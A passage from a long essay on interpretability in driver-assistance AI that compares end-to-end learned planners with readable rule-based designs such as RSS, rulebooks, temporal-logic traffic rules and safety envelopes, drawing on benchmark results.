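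*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem, a form of causal confusion in which a model that imitates an expert learns a cue that accompanies the right action but is not the reason for it.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the light learns to brake when it is on. If someone covers the dashboard, the network has to learn from the pedestrian in the road instead, and it drives better with less information.

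The paper's experiments used simple control tasks and Atari games. In the games, the screen displayed the player's previous action as a number. In Pong, a network given this number predicted the expert's moves better than one without it, even on examples it had not trained on. But it scored lower when it played the game. The paper also reports results by Wang and colleagues from driving in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. Networks that received the car's past positions imitated the demonstrations better, but drove about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average, though the number of collisions varied widely.

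Ordinary validation misses the problem because the test examples come from the same drivers as the training examples, so the light and the braking occur together in both. They stop occurring together only when the network is driving and its output determines when the car brakes.

Current driving models still show signs of relying on shortcuts. In *CausalVAD*, Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave false speeds to VAD-tiny, a small end-to-end model. When they set the speed to zero, the average error in its planned path rose from 0.74 to 6.94 metres, and the share of plans that led to a collision rose from 0.44% to 4.02%. This is limited evidence of a shortcut, because a planner has good reason to use the car's speed. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 30 metres in three seconds, and a planner that receives a speed of zero should plan a much shorter path. The average error of Tang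 and colleagues' own model, which they trained to avoid such shortcuts, also rose, from 0.54 to 4.80 metres.

Oh and Lee cite stronger evidence from earlier research, in which models achieved competitive results using only the car's own motion and its navigation commands. These models received no camera images, so they could not respond to a pedestrian. Their good scores show that the usual test, which compares the planned path with the one a human drove, does not measure whether a model responds to traffic.

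Oh and Lee showed people and AI models videos of the moments before an accident and asked them whether to stop, slow down or keep going. They then hid either the object that caused the accident, an irrelevant object or part of the background. People changed their decisions mostly when the cause was hidden. One model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, changed its decision in 45.7% of cases when either the cause or an irrelevant object was hidden, and in 45.8% when part of the background was. These nearly equal rates suggest that the model was not relying on the object that caused the accident. This would also be true if its answers were changing at random, which could produce the same pattern.

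Developers have tried several remedies. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes an earlier model, ChauffeurNet, for which information about the car's past motion was randomly withheld during training so that the model could not always rely on it. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) proposes processing the scene and the car's own motion separately before combining them. These are all research models, and most are probably much smaller than those in production cars, so it is unknown how common the problem is on the road.

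Research on causal confusion supports the premise that reviewers need to know what a model's decisions depend on, since two models with the same score can depend on different things. But it also weakens the premise that reviewers cannot learn this from an opaque model. De Haan and colleagues, and Oh and Lee, found false cues by changing a model's inputs and observing its behavior, without interpreting its weights.

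This method can find a cue only if the tester thinks to test for it. Rudin describes a neural network for reading X-rays that had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which indicated the type of X-ray machine, not the patient's condition. A tester who hid only bones and organs, one at a time, would have missed it.

### After a fault or a crash

Opacity also makes faults harder to repair. Tech Briefs, a trade magazine, argues that if engineers cannot discover why a driver-assistance AI made a wrong decision, they will struggle to prevent the same mistake from happening again.

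Suppose a car brakes sharply under a motorway bridge. If a written rule caused the braking, an engineer can find the condition, correct it and check what else the correction affects. If an end-to-end model caused it, the maker can retrain the model on more examples of bridges. The car may then pass under the same bridge smoothly, but the engineers do not know whether it has learned to recognise bridges or to ignore large dark shapes. In the second case, it may also ignore a lorry across the road, which the maker can test for only if somebody thinks of that situation.

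A Level 2 driver is legally responsible for a car whose software only its maker, or perhaps nobody, understands. Rudin sees a similar conflict in other fields, where the companies that profit from a model do not necessarily bear the consequences of its mistakes. If a car swerves and crashes because the driver fails to correct it in time, the driver may need to show that the system was defective, not merely that it swerved.

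TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge* argues that companies will have to explain their cars' behaviour once liability shifts to them at Level 4. Its author co-founded a company that develops rule-based AI and so has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The law could instead make the manufacturer pay whenever its system caused a crash, regardless of why the model acted as it did. The victim would then need a reliable record of what the car and the driver did, but not an explanation.

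Drivers also need to predict what the car will do to override it in time. A driver who knew that Ford's assistance ignored stationary vehicles at high speed could at least watch for them. A learned model may stop for one stationary car and not for the next, for reasons that nobody could put in a manual. But this argument supports consistent behaviour more than inspection, because drivers never see the planner's formula. An opaque model that always behaved consistently would be easier to supervise than a readable one with hundreds of exceptions.

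### The case for opaque models

If an end-to-end model drives better than the alternatives, rejecting it would lead to more deaths, which matters more to the people at risk than whether a reviewer understands its weights. At the current American death rate, a model that reduced deaths by 20% would save 220 lives in every 100 billion miles.

It is hard to know that such a model drives better. *Automated Driving System Safety* cites RAND's estimate that demonstrating a 20% improvement would take 5 billion miles, so makers can't prove their claim with road tests, for the same statistical reasons that reviewers can't trust those tests. Published scores don't settle the question either. Tang and colleagues report that VAD, the larger version of the model above, planned paths that were on average only 0.62 metres from the human driver's. But in a simulator where its decisions affected what happened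 next, it succeeded in only 17% of the tests, compared with 49% for the best model they list.

Koopman and Widen add that lowering overall risk is not enough, and that makers should also avoid negligent driving by the computer and avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, for example by protecting a car's occupants at the expense of cyclists. But a regulator could check for both by counting cyclists' injuries and observing how the car drives. If strong evidence of a large benefit ever emerged, these criteria would not justify rejecting a model merely for being opaque.

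Defenders of learned models also point out that written rules fail in situations nobody foresaw. An engineer may write rules for cars, lorries and pedestrians but none for a mattress that has fallen off a van. A network trained on thousands of objects on roads may steer around the mattress without such a rule.

One answer is that a reader can find gaps in rules, such as the two-second rule's failure behind a much slower car, while the gaps in learned models are harder to find. This answer weakens as the rules multiply, because nobody can foresee every interaction between thousands of rules. People can also struggle for years to understand code that others wrote, as they did with the diesel software.

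Human drivers are also opaque, so it seems unfair to demand more of a machine. An examiner watches a learner drive for less than an hour, without inspecting the learner's brain, and issues a licence that may last for decades.

Driving examiners know a great deal about people in advance. They don't need to test whether a learner who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat. They have no such shared background with a neural network. Human errors are also largely independent, whereas a software fault is present in every car that runs the software. If a fault appears once in 10 million miles, a single driver will probably never experience it, but a million cars each driving 1,000 miles a month will produce 100 cases every month. Still, understanding human drivers' weaknesses is not enough to make driving safe. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on American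 roads in 2025, mostly in crashes involving ordinary human drivers.

Medicine provides the best objection. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it relieves pain. The test of a treatment is whether patients who receive it do better than similar patients who do not, and a good trial can show this without explaining why.

A drug, however, stays the same after the trial. If its manufacturer changed the formula every month, regulators would not accept last year's results. Trials also assign patients to groups at random, whereas drivers choose their own cars and when to use driver assistance.

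Carmakers could meet both conditions by freezing the software and activating a new version in randomly selected cars. The following calculation shows how long such a trial would need to run to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% reduction at the usual 5% significance level. It assumes two groups of 100,000 cars, with each car driving 1,000 assisted miles a month.

| Outcome | Distance needed in each group | Duration |
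|---|---|---|
| Reported crashes (190 per 100 million miles) | 186 million miles | About 2 months |
| Deaths (1.10 per 100 million miles) | 32 billion miles | About 27 years |

The comparison with medicine works for ordinary crashes but not for deaths. Fewer minor crashes do not guarantee fewer deaths, because a model could avoid most minor collisions and still drive into a stationary fire engine at full speed. Carmakers could run such trials, and a demand for comprehensible models is no reason not to, but a trial also exposes the public to the system before anyone knows the result.

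### Rudin's alternative

Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, designers should use models that are interpretable from the start, rather than black boxes explained by a second model. She rejects the assumption behind much of this debate that people must choose between a model they understand and one that performs well.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. A machine-learning algorithm produced three short rules that use only age, sex and the number of earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the rules were about as accurate as COMPAS. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by no more than 1%, but understanding the results helped her team find mistakes in the data and make better predictions.

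She is equally critical of explanations that people add afterwards. An explanation that always matched the original model could replace it. If an explanation matches only 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and nobody knows which ones. Even when its prediction matches the model's, its reasons may be wrong.

A defender of end-to-end driving can reply that Rudin's evidence comes mostly from courts, hospitals, power grids and banks. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a person's age. A camera supplies millions of pixels, none of which means anything by itself. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that interpretability is much harder to define in that field. She claims only that designers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy.

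This reply is convincing for perception but less so for planning. Once perception has produced a list of objects with positions and speeds, the planner has the kind of structured data Rudin has in mind. The defender can answer that such a list may record a pedestrian at the kerb but not that she is looking at her phone, which an end-to-end model can use. Engineers could add her gaze to the list, but only after realising that it matters.

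Rudin proposes two rules that regulators could adopt. The stricter one would prohibit black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. The milder one would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The milder rule would suit driver assistance well. It would require a maker that submits an end-to-end planner to report how a readable planner performed in the same tests, so the reviewer could see how much better, if at all, the opaque one performed. However, the maker has little reason to build a good readable planner that would compete with its own product. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to keep organisations careful, but that works only if outsiders can see the comparison.

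### What reviewers can reasonably demand

Critics of opaque models could be asking for three different things, and the arguments support them to very different degrees.

Reviewers should not have to understand every weight in a driving model. Nobody can do this for a large network, and since cars need neural networks to recognise objects, requiring it would rule out practically all modern driver assistance, including systems with readable planners. Reviewers also do not need this level of detail, just as an engineer does not need to know the position of every atom in a brake disc to approve it.

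A maker could meet a demand to explain every decision without making the car any safer. Oh and Lee trained models to describe how an accident could have been avoided before choosing an action. After this training, one model chose to stop or slow down in 69% of videos of normal driving, compared with 25% without it, and was no better at identifying the cause of an accident. Tang and colleagues show another model slowing down safely for a car that cut in, but giving a nonexistent low-clearance overpass as the reason. An investigator can check an explanation against other evidence, but a reviewer should not approve a car because its explanations sound sensible.

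It is still justified to demand that every safety-relevant limit be stated and checked. This demand does not rely on the weakest premise in the argument against opaque models, that reviewers must know what a system's decisions depend on. That premise is weak because reviewers often need to know only what the system cannot do.

For example, the maker might state that the car never changes lane if this would force an approaching driver to brake harder than 3 m/s², assuming a one-second reaction time. If the approaching car is 10 m/s faster, it gets 10 metres closer during the reaction time and another 10²/(2 × 3) = 17 metres closer while braking, so the gap must be at least 27 metres. Separate software, like openpilot's safety code, can block any lane change that breaks this limit, and a reviewer can check the arithmetic and test the block.

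But the block depends on the perception network, so the maker also has to state how far away and how reliably that network detects other vehicles. Statistics are more useful here than for deaths, because every recorded vehicle counts as a test. By the same formula as before, if the network makes 30,000 independent detections without a miss, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one vehicle in 10,000. This holds only for vehicles and conditions like those in the recordings, so 30,000 detections of cars in daylight are weak evidence that the network will detect a motorcycle in the rain.

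Unnecessary braking is harder to limit. A car that brakes for a shadow keeps a safe distance from everything ahead, but it may cause a rear-end crash. The maker could forbid hard braking unless a separate detector has found an obstacle, but that limit would also stop an end-to-end model from braking hard for a real danger the detector missed.

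## Building a system whose decision rules can be read

A maker that agrees to state every safety-relevant limit still has to decide how much of the driving to leave to a trained network. If its engineers write down more of the decision rules, a reviewer can check more of the system by reading them, but the engineers have to foresee more situations.

### Four designs

The table starts with the design that leaves least to learning.

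| Design | What a specialist can read | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules | Every condition, action and parameter | How the perception network recognises objects |
| Written cost function with learned perception | The candidate paths, the cost terms and each path's score | Why perception reported an object or missed one |
| Learned planner inside a safety envelope | The limits, and which of them a rejected plan broke | Why the planner proposed that plan |
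| End-to-end model | The inputs, the outputs and sometimes estimates in between | What caused the decision |

A written rule can fit on one line. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, describe the Intelligent Driver Model, a rule for following another car that is more than 20 years old:

acceleration = a·(1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²)

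Here v is the car's speed, v₀ is its target speed, s is the gap to the car ahead and s* is a safety margin. Engineers also choose the acceleration limit a and the exponent δ. Suppose a is 1 m/s², v₀ is 33 m/s, δ is 4 and s* is 45 metres. At 30 m/s, the car slows at about 0.25 m/s² if the gap is 60 metres, holds its speed if the gap is 80 metres and speeds up slightly if the gap is 90 metres. A reviewer can work out these results with a calculator. But the rule only controls speed within a lane, and engineers need further rules for merging, changing lanes or passing a cyclist.

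A cost function covers more situations than rules that prescribe an action for each one, because engineers describe what makes a path good. PDM-Closed, a planner built by Dauner and colleagues, combines five target speeds with three lane positions to create 15 candidate paths. It simulates each path as if other road users will keep their present speed and direction, then scores it for progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. The car follows the highest-scoring path, or brakes hard if that path would lead to a collision within two seconds. A specialist can use a log of the 15 scores to see why the planner selected a path and how close the other scores were.

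In *Glass-Box Automated Driving*, Bellone, Sell and Soe consider a fully readable system impractical for complex traffic. They recommend learned models for detecting objects and written rules for decisions such as lane changes.

With a safety envelope, the specialist checks only that the planner's path stays within stated limits, not why the planner proposed it. The planner can then be any kind of model, including an end-to-end one.

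Some end-to-end models without an envelope can still be partly inspected. UniAD, a research model from 2023, estimates where other cars are and where they will go before it plans a path. A specialist can display those estimates, but they do not show how the planner uses them. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) shows a simulated run in which a car was standing still 20 metres ahead. UniAD detected the car, but its planner kept going and hit it after four seconds. A conventional planner that received the same detections drove around the car.

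Developers can also use written rules to train a model, as *Plan-R1* (2025) does by rewarding a planner for following them. After this training, the planner avoided speeding in one example where it might otherwise have sped. The reward reflects what the developers wanted, but the finished model can still break the rules on the road.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of explicit limits is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance supplier Mobileye. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) require that a car never cause a crash and that it allow for reasonable mistakes by others. They do not require it to avoid every crash, because no car can guarantee that. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway, for example, cannot stop other cars from driving into it.

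Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit the car in front, do not cut in recklessly, do not insist on your right of way, take care where you cannot see far, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the car behind must keep at least this distance:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − u²/(2b_max)

| Term | Meaning |
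|---|---|
| d | Smallest safe gap between the two cars |
| v | Speed of the car behind |
| u | Speed of the car in front |
| ρ | Response time of the car behind |
| a | Highest acceleration of the car behind during its response time |
| b_min | Braking that the car behind will at least achieve afterwards |
| b_max | Hardest braking that it expects from the car in front |

The formula assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as b_max allows while the car behind keeps accelerating for ρ seconds before it reacts. The first two terms are the distance the car behind covers before it reacts, and the third is its braking distance from the higher speed it has reached by then. The last term is the braking distance of the car in front, which adds to the available room. If the result is negative because the car in front is much faster, the safe distance is zero.

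Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, ρ is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 m/s² and b_max is 8 m/s². If b_min is 4 m/s², then

d = 15 + 0.25 + 31²/8 − 30²/16 = 79 metres.

If b_min is 6 m/s², the third term falls from 120 to 80 metres and d is only 39 metres.

Both cars use the same published formula, but one stays 2.6 seconds behind the car in front and the other 1.3. A maker that discloses the formula but not b_min therefore tells a reviewer very little about how closely its car will follow. Setting b_min too high can also lead to a crash. Suppose the maker assumes 6 m/s², but a car with worn tyres and a heavy trailer can brake at only 4 m/s². If it follows at 39 metres and the car in front brakes at 8 m/s², it will hit that car at about 64 km/h.

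The other parameters contain assumptions too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that their proof fails if the car in front brakes harder than b_max. A maker could guard against this by setting b_max extremely high, but the car would then treat all moving traffic as if it were standing still and, with b_min at 4, keep 135 metres away at this speed. The researchers want regulators to set the values, because these determine what one road user may assume about another. The proof also assumes that b_min is lower than b_max, which a reviewer should check.

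In driver assistance, the response time ρ depends on who is expected to brake. Half a second may be realistic for software, but 1.5 seconds would still be optimistic for a driver who has to notice that the system is not braking. With b_min at 6, raising ρ from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds increases the safe distance from 39 to 82 metres. A maker that uses the software's response time is assuming the software will react.

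### What RSS requires when the gap is too small

When the gap falls below *d*, the car behind may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time. It must then brake by at least *b_min* until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped and the gap is still too small, it must stay where it is.

The proof that this prevents rear-end crashes assumes that a car starts with a safe gap. Before the car can hit the one in front, the gap must first become unsafe. At that moment, it is still just large enough for the required braking, so the car either restores a safe gap or stops in time. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes unsafe, so nobody has to predict traffic minutes ahead. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked the proof for following distance with theorem-proving software and carried it over to program code. That is strong evidence for the mathematics, but it does not cover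 a blinded sensor or an icy road.

RSS also sets a safe sideways distance. It assumes two neighbouring cars drift towards each other during the response time and then correct. Suppose neither car is moving sideways at first, the response time ρ is 0.5 seconds, and both can accelerate and brake sideways at 1 m/s². Each then moves 0.25 metres towards the other. With a required final margin of 0.2 metres, the cars need 0.7 metres between them.

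A situation counts as dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. If being too close in one direction were enough, two cars could never drive next to each other. The required response depends on which distance became unsafe last. Cars that were side by side must stop drifting toward each other, while a car that was following another must brake. If the other driver fails to respond, the car must also try to escape, for example by moving within its lane, unless that would endanger anyone else.

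### Ranking the rules

Limits such as these do not specify what a car should do when it cannot satisfy all of them. With a cost function, the car adds up the penalties for each option and chooses the lowest total, which can produce trade-offs that nobody intended. If the penalty is 20 points for crossing a solid line and 1 point for each second of delay, the car will cross the line to save 21 seconds.

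In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) rank the rules instead. They developed the method for self-driving cars at nuTonomy. In a rulebook, a less important rule matters only when the more important ones do not distinguish between the options. If the rule against crossing the line ranks above saving time, no amount of saved time can justify crossing it.

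Each rule has a measure of how badly an outcome violates it. The speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, and the rule against harming people might use the kinetic energy transferred to them. Even when a car can no longer avoid hitting someone, slowing down as much as possible therefore still reduces the violation.

Suppose an obstacle blocks the lane and the car is too close to stop. If avoiding collisions ranks above staying behind a double line, the car crosses the line. Now suppose an oncoming car is in the other lane. In an example from Censi and colleagues, avoiding collisions that would be the car's own fault ranks above avoiding other collisions, so the car hits the obstacle. A reviewer may well object to this order because, unless a rule about harm to people ranks higher, it would also make the car hit a pedestrian who had stepped into the road instead of scraping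 the oncoming car. The reviewer can find this out by reading the ranking, before anyone is hurt.

A rulebook can leave some rules unranked. For a car approaching a parked van, one rule might be to stay in the lane and another to keep a minimum clearance. The car squeezes past if staying in the lane ranks higher, and crosses the lane marking if clearance does. If neither rule is ranked above the other, the developer can choose either action, and a reviewer needs to know which.

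The minimum clearance could be learned from data on how local people drive. Censi and colleagues suggest learning such values while giving safety rules higher priority. The learned clearance is a single number in metres, which a reviewer can read far more easily than a network's weights. But if local drivers pass cyclists too closely, the number will be too small, and the higher-priority rules will help only if they protect cyclists adequately.

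Strict ranking also has drawbacks. If the top rule minimises the predicted energy of a collision, a one-joule difference between two uncertain predictions outweighs every lower rule. Engineers need to decide which differences are too small to count, and document that threshold too. A fixed order may also be too simple. Suryana (2026), in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, interviewed experts about everyday manoeuvres and found that the reasons for a manoeuvre depend on context and that several often apply at once.

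### Writing traffic rules as formulas

Temporal logic is a notation for statements about what happens over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". According to *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), researchers have used it for German traffic rules on motorways, dual carriageways and intersections.

One of these rules requires drivers to keep far enough from the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. *SanDRA* (2025) expresses the rule with two statements that are either true or false at each moment. "Precedes" is true when another vehicle is ahead of the car, and "keeps_safe_distance" is true when the gap exceeds the required distance. A simple formula for the rule is

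always (precedes → keeps_safe_distance)

where the arrow means "if the first is true, the second must be too".

Suppose a van travelling at 30 metres per second moves into the lane 35 metres ahead of the car. The table uses the RSS distance with b_min set to 6 m/s² and the other parameters unchanged.

| Time | Van ahead | Car's speed | Gap | Required gap | If-then statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
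| 0 s | No | 30 m/s | – | – | True, because no vehicle is ahead |
| 1 s | Yes | 30 m/s | 35.0 m | 39.1 m | False |
| 2 s | Yes | 29 m/s | 35.5 m | 33.5 m | True |
| 3 s | Yes | 29 m/s | 36.5 m | 33.5 m | True |

The formula is false for the whole trip because the statement fails at one second. That seems unfair to the car, which did not create the short gap and corrected it within a second. An engineer could allow for this with a different formula:

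always (precedes → eventually, within 2 seconds, keeps_safe_distance)

This formula is true on the same trip, but it has a loophole. A car could follow too closely for 1.9 seconds, drop back for a moment, then close up again, and repeat this indefinitely. A better version would allow the two seconds only after another vehicle has cut in. Writing the rule as a formula makes it possible to search for such loopholes, which people can miss for years while arguing about "a reasonable time to restore the gap".

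A rule written as a formula still has to be interpreted. The distance formula in *SanDRA* leaves out the acceleration that RSS allows for during the response time. With the same numbers, at 30 metres per second, *SanDRA* requires 34 metres and RSS requires 39, so a car that keeps 36 metres would comply only with the *SanDRA* version of the law.

Software can evaluate formulas like these on any recorded trip, whatever kind of planner was driving. *Towards formalization and monitoring of microscopic traffic parameters using temporal logic* (2021) applies them to simulated motorway traffic to find speeding, unsafe braking and unsafe following. Companies now want to sell similar evidence to carmakers. Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI* reports on a venture that says it translates traffic laws into machine-readable rules. Its technology chief says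 these rules will produce evidence for European type approval.

### Checking a learned planner step by step

A formula that evaluates a recorded trip finds a violation afterwards. A safety envelope applies its limits before the car moves, in a cycle that repeats several times a second:

1. Perception lists the road users nearby, with their positions and speeds.
2. The learned planner proposes a path for the next few seconds.
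3. The envelope forecasts where the others will go and tests the path against each limit.
4. It accepts a path that satisfies every limit. If a small change would be enough, it can alter the path, for example by reducing the acceleration. Otherwise it rejects the path.
5. After a rejection, the car follows another planner's proposal or a simple fallback, such as braking in a straight line.

RSS makes it easy to alter a path, because the car can calculate a limit on its own acceleration for each vehicle around it and apply the lowest. If the planned acceleration is 1 m/s², the limit for the car ahead is 2 m/s² and a merging lorry requires braking at 4 m/s², the car brakes at 4 m/s².

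Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026), in *Mosaic*, tested an envelope that accepts or rejects paths but does not alter them. Two planners each proposed a path. One used PDM-Closed, and the other used a learned model with some written rules added. The envelope rejected any path that would cause a collision within two seconds if the other road users kept their speed and direction. A written scoring function then chose between the remaining paths. If the envelope rejected both, the car braked at 8 m/s².

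Le Large and colleagues ran 1,118 simulated scenarios, each about 15 seconds long. The car caused 40 collisions without the check and 16 with it. With either planner alone and its original, weaker check, the car caused 25. When they combined the new check with only one planner, the car caused 15 or 17 collisions, depending on the planner, so the check and the harder braking made the car safer, not the second planner. The second planner did improve the overall driving score. The log records which proposal the envelope rejected and why, but it doesn't show why the learned model proposed a dangerous path.

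### How the check fails

An envelope depends on perception. If the real gap is 30 metres but perception estimates it at 45, a path that needs 39 metres passes the check. If perception fails to detect a trailer, the system has no gap to check.

Wrong forecasts have the same effect. Le Large and colleagues attribute four of the 16 remaining collisions in *Mosaic* to perception noise and to the assumption that other road users will keep their speed and direction. They attribute the other 12 to faults in the simulation or its scoring, such as scenarios that begin just before an unavoidable crash. That judgement is plausible, but it comes from the system's designers.

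A designer can reduce the first problem by giving the envelope its own source of information, such as radar when the planner relies on cameras. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent subsystems detect each object. A second network trained on the same camera images would help much less, because both networks could miss the same trailer.

Limits that are too cautious cause needless braking. Suppose the car keeps the required 79 metres at 30 metres per second (108 km/h), and another car, five metres long, moves into the middle of the gap at the same speed, leaving 37 metres. With b_min at 4 m/s², RSS makes the car brake at 4 m/s² until it has slowed to about 90 km/h, although nobody ahead has braked. With b_min at 6, it needs to slow by less than 2 km/h. Drivers who experience the larger slowdown every few minutes will press the accelerator to override it, and may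 do so again when the braking is necessary.

The envelope in *Mosaic* rejected both paths in 0.12% of the time steps, which amounts to about 20 seconds of emergency braking in 4.6 hours of simulated driving. The scenarios include many turns, lane changes and crowded streets, so the rate on an ordinary trip should be lower. It would have to be much lower before people would accept it in a car.

The most serious failure occurs when the envelope rejects a path and leaves no safe alternative. Le Large and colleagues exempt the emergency stop from checking because it is the last resort, but an emergency stop can itself cause a collision. Suppose a lorry is following 30 metres behind the car, and both are travelling at 25 m/s. If the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lorry brakes at 5 m/s² after one second, the lorry would need a gap of 48 metres to avoid hitting the car.

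The fallback can also come too late. With a two-second limit, the check first rejects a path towards a stationary object when the car is 2v metres away, where v is its speed in metres per second. Braking at 8 m/s² takes v²/16 metres, so the car can stop in time only below 32 m/s, or 115 km/h. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 4 m/s², that speed falls to 58 km/h. Le Large and colleagues deliberately kept their check simple for a benchmark whose speeds reach only about 54 km/h. If a maker used the same two-second limit in a motorway system, a reviewer could find the problem with this simple calculation.

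The remedy is to accept a path only if the fallback will still work at the end of the next step. RSS does this for following distance by requiring enough room to brake before braking becomes necessary. For the remaining cases, a rulebook is more useful than a test that only accepts or rejects. Censi and colleagues deliberately left a category of impossible outcomes out of their rulebooks, so the car can always choose the least bad outcome.

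### Does readability cost performance?

In 2023, a largely rule-based planner won the main public contest for planning software. The contest used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. It scores each planner from 0 to 100 on progress, comfort, speed and distance from danger, and a planner usually gets zero for a scenario if its car causes a collision or leaves the road.

In a test of 1,118 scenarios resembling those in the contest, Dauner and colleagues' PDM-Closed scored 92 when other cars reacted to it and 93 when they replayed recorded movements. The Intelligent Driver Model scored 77 and 76, and the best learned planner scored 72 and 73. Dauner and colleagues placed first of 25 teams in the contest with a version of PDM-Closed that added a neural network to predict the human driver's route. The network changed only the part of the path more than two seconds ahead,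 so it had practically no effect on how the car drove.

The contest that produced that result favoured written rules in several ways. The planners received perfect information about other road users and a detailed map. PDM-Closed never changed lanes, and it chose its paths with a scoring function that closely resembled the contest's. The other cars, when they reacted, followed the Intelligent Driver Model, the simpler model that PDM-Closed extends.

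Learned planners have since caught up. The table shows scores on the same 1,118 scenarios. A one-point drop is equivalent to about 11 scenarios going from a perfect score to zero.

| Planner | Type | Recorded traffic | Reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (2023) | Written rules and cost function | 92.8 | 92.1 |
| Look's best textbook planner (2026) | Written cost function | 90.0 | 90.4 |
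| FlowDrive (2025) | Learned | 91.2 | 85.4 |
| CaRL (2025) | Learned | 93.9 | 93.1 |
| FlowDrive with added rules (2025) | Hybrid | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| Mosaic (2026) | Hybrid | 95.6 | 94.2 |

*CaRL* (2025) describes its planner, which learned by trial and error in simulation, as the first purely learned one to beat PDM-Closed in both kinds of traffic. *Look* lists it at 91.3 and 90.6, which would put it slightly behind PDM-Closed. Either way, the 2023 gap of about 20 points has closed.

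The two versions of FlowDrive make the most informative comparison because they share the same learned model. Adding written rules raised its score in reacting traffic from 85.4 to 93.0. Hybrids also did best in *Mosaic*'s tests on interPlan, a set of 80 unusual scenarios with roadworks, crashed cars and jaywalkers. PDM-Closed scored 41, FlowDrive alone 37, FlowDrive with rules 44 and Mosaic 54. These low scores are a reason to be cautious about relying on the scores above 90, whichever planner one prefers.

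Learning can also produce rules that people can read. In *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025), an algorithm learned rules for scoring paths by combining readable descriptions of 63 conditions and 20 actions. On recorded traffic, its rules scored 94 on the same scale, compared with 93 for rules written by experts and 81 for a neural network that scored the paths, so using readable rules did not lower performance in this case.

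The choice of simulated traffic may still hide some strengths of learned planners. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) replaced the Intelligent Driver Model with learned background cars that behaved more like human drivers, and reported that this better showed learned planners' advantages in complex traffic. However, *RAD-LAD* (2026) reports that a newer rule-based planner, which can change its route as it drives, significantly outperforms PDM-Closed and recent hybrids. Some of PDM-Closed's weaknesses in unusual scenarios therefore come from its fixed design, not from written rules in general.

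None of the planners in the table has to interpret camera images. Look's experiment is closer to real driving because it uses HUGSIM, a simulator that creates realistic camera images from recorded drives and adds other cars. Look kept UniAD's perception unchanged and replaced only its learned planner with one of 16 textbook planners, none of them tuned for this simulator.

Nine of the 16 planners scored higher than UniAD's own planner and seven scored lower. The best, a textbook planner, raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. It searches for a path that the car can physically drive and then optimises a written cost function. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenarios, while the textbook planner hit one in 13. The textbook planner did no better than UniAD's when another car steered towards the vehicle it was driving, because UniAD's forecasts did not predict the turn.

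A readable planner can therefore beat a learned one when both use the same imperfect perception. But UniAD is an old model, and a newer learned model, WA-JEPA, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. HUGSIM also does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, which helps a planner that drives around stationary cars. In nuPlan, which does penalise this, the planner that did best in HUGSIM scored only 81.6 on recorded traffic.

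Newer end-to-end models may also have trouble with traffic rules, but there is little evidence. *DriveCombo* (2026) tested UniAD and another older model, VAD, on 15 short routes where several traffic rules applied at once. UniAD's driving score was 27.6 on these routes and 45.8 on an established benchmark, while VAD's scores were 26.7 and 42.4. The routes also differed from the benchmark in other ways, so the traffic rules may not explain the whole drop.

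These results make it hard for a driver-assistance maker to justify an unreadable planner on performance alone when the perception system already supplies a reliable list of road users. No public benchmark compares readable planners with the best end-to-end models in production cars, so the results do not show that a readable planner would match them in that setting.

Look's method would let a maker run that comparison on its own system, provided its end-to-end model reports the objects it detects. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so the learned planner was at fault. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the comparison could not show whether planning or perception was to blame.

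## Inspecting the parts that are learned

A reviewer cannot read a neural network like a list of rules, but can experiment on it by running the same recorded scene again with something changed.

Suppose a car with an end-to-end model is being tested in a town. The car ahead is slowing down, a pedestrian is standing at the kerb next to a crossing, and the model brakes. The pedestrian and the car ahead are both good reasons to brake, so nobody watching the test would notice a problem. But if the model responded only to the car ahead, it may not brake for the same pedestrian on an empty road.

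### Heat maps

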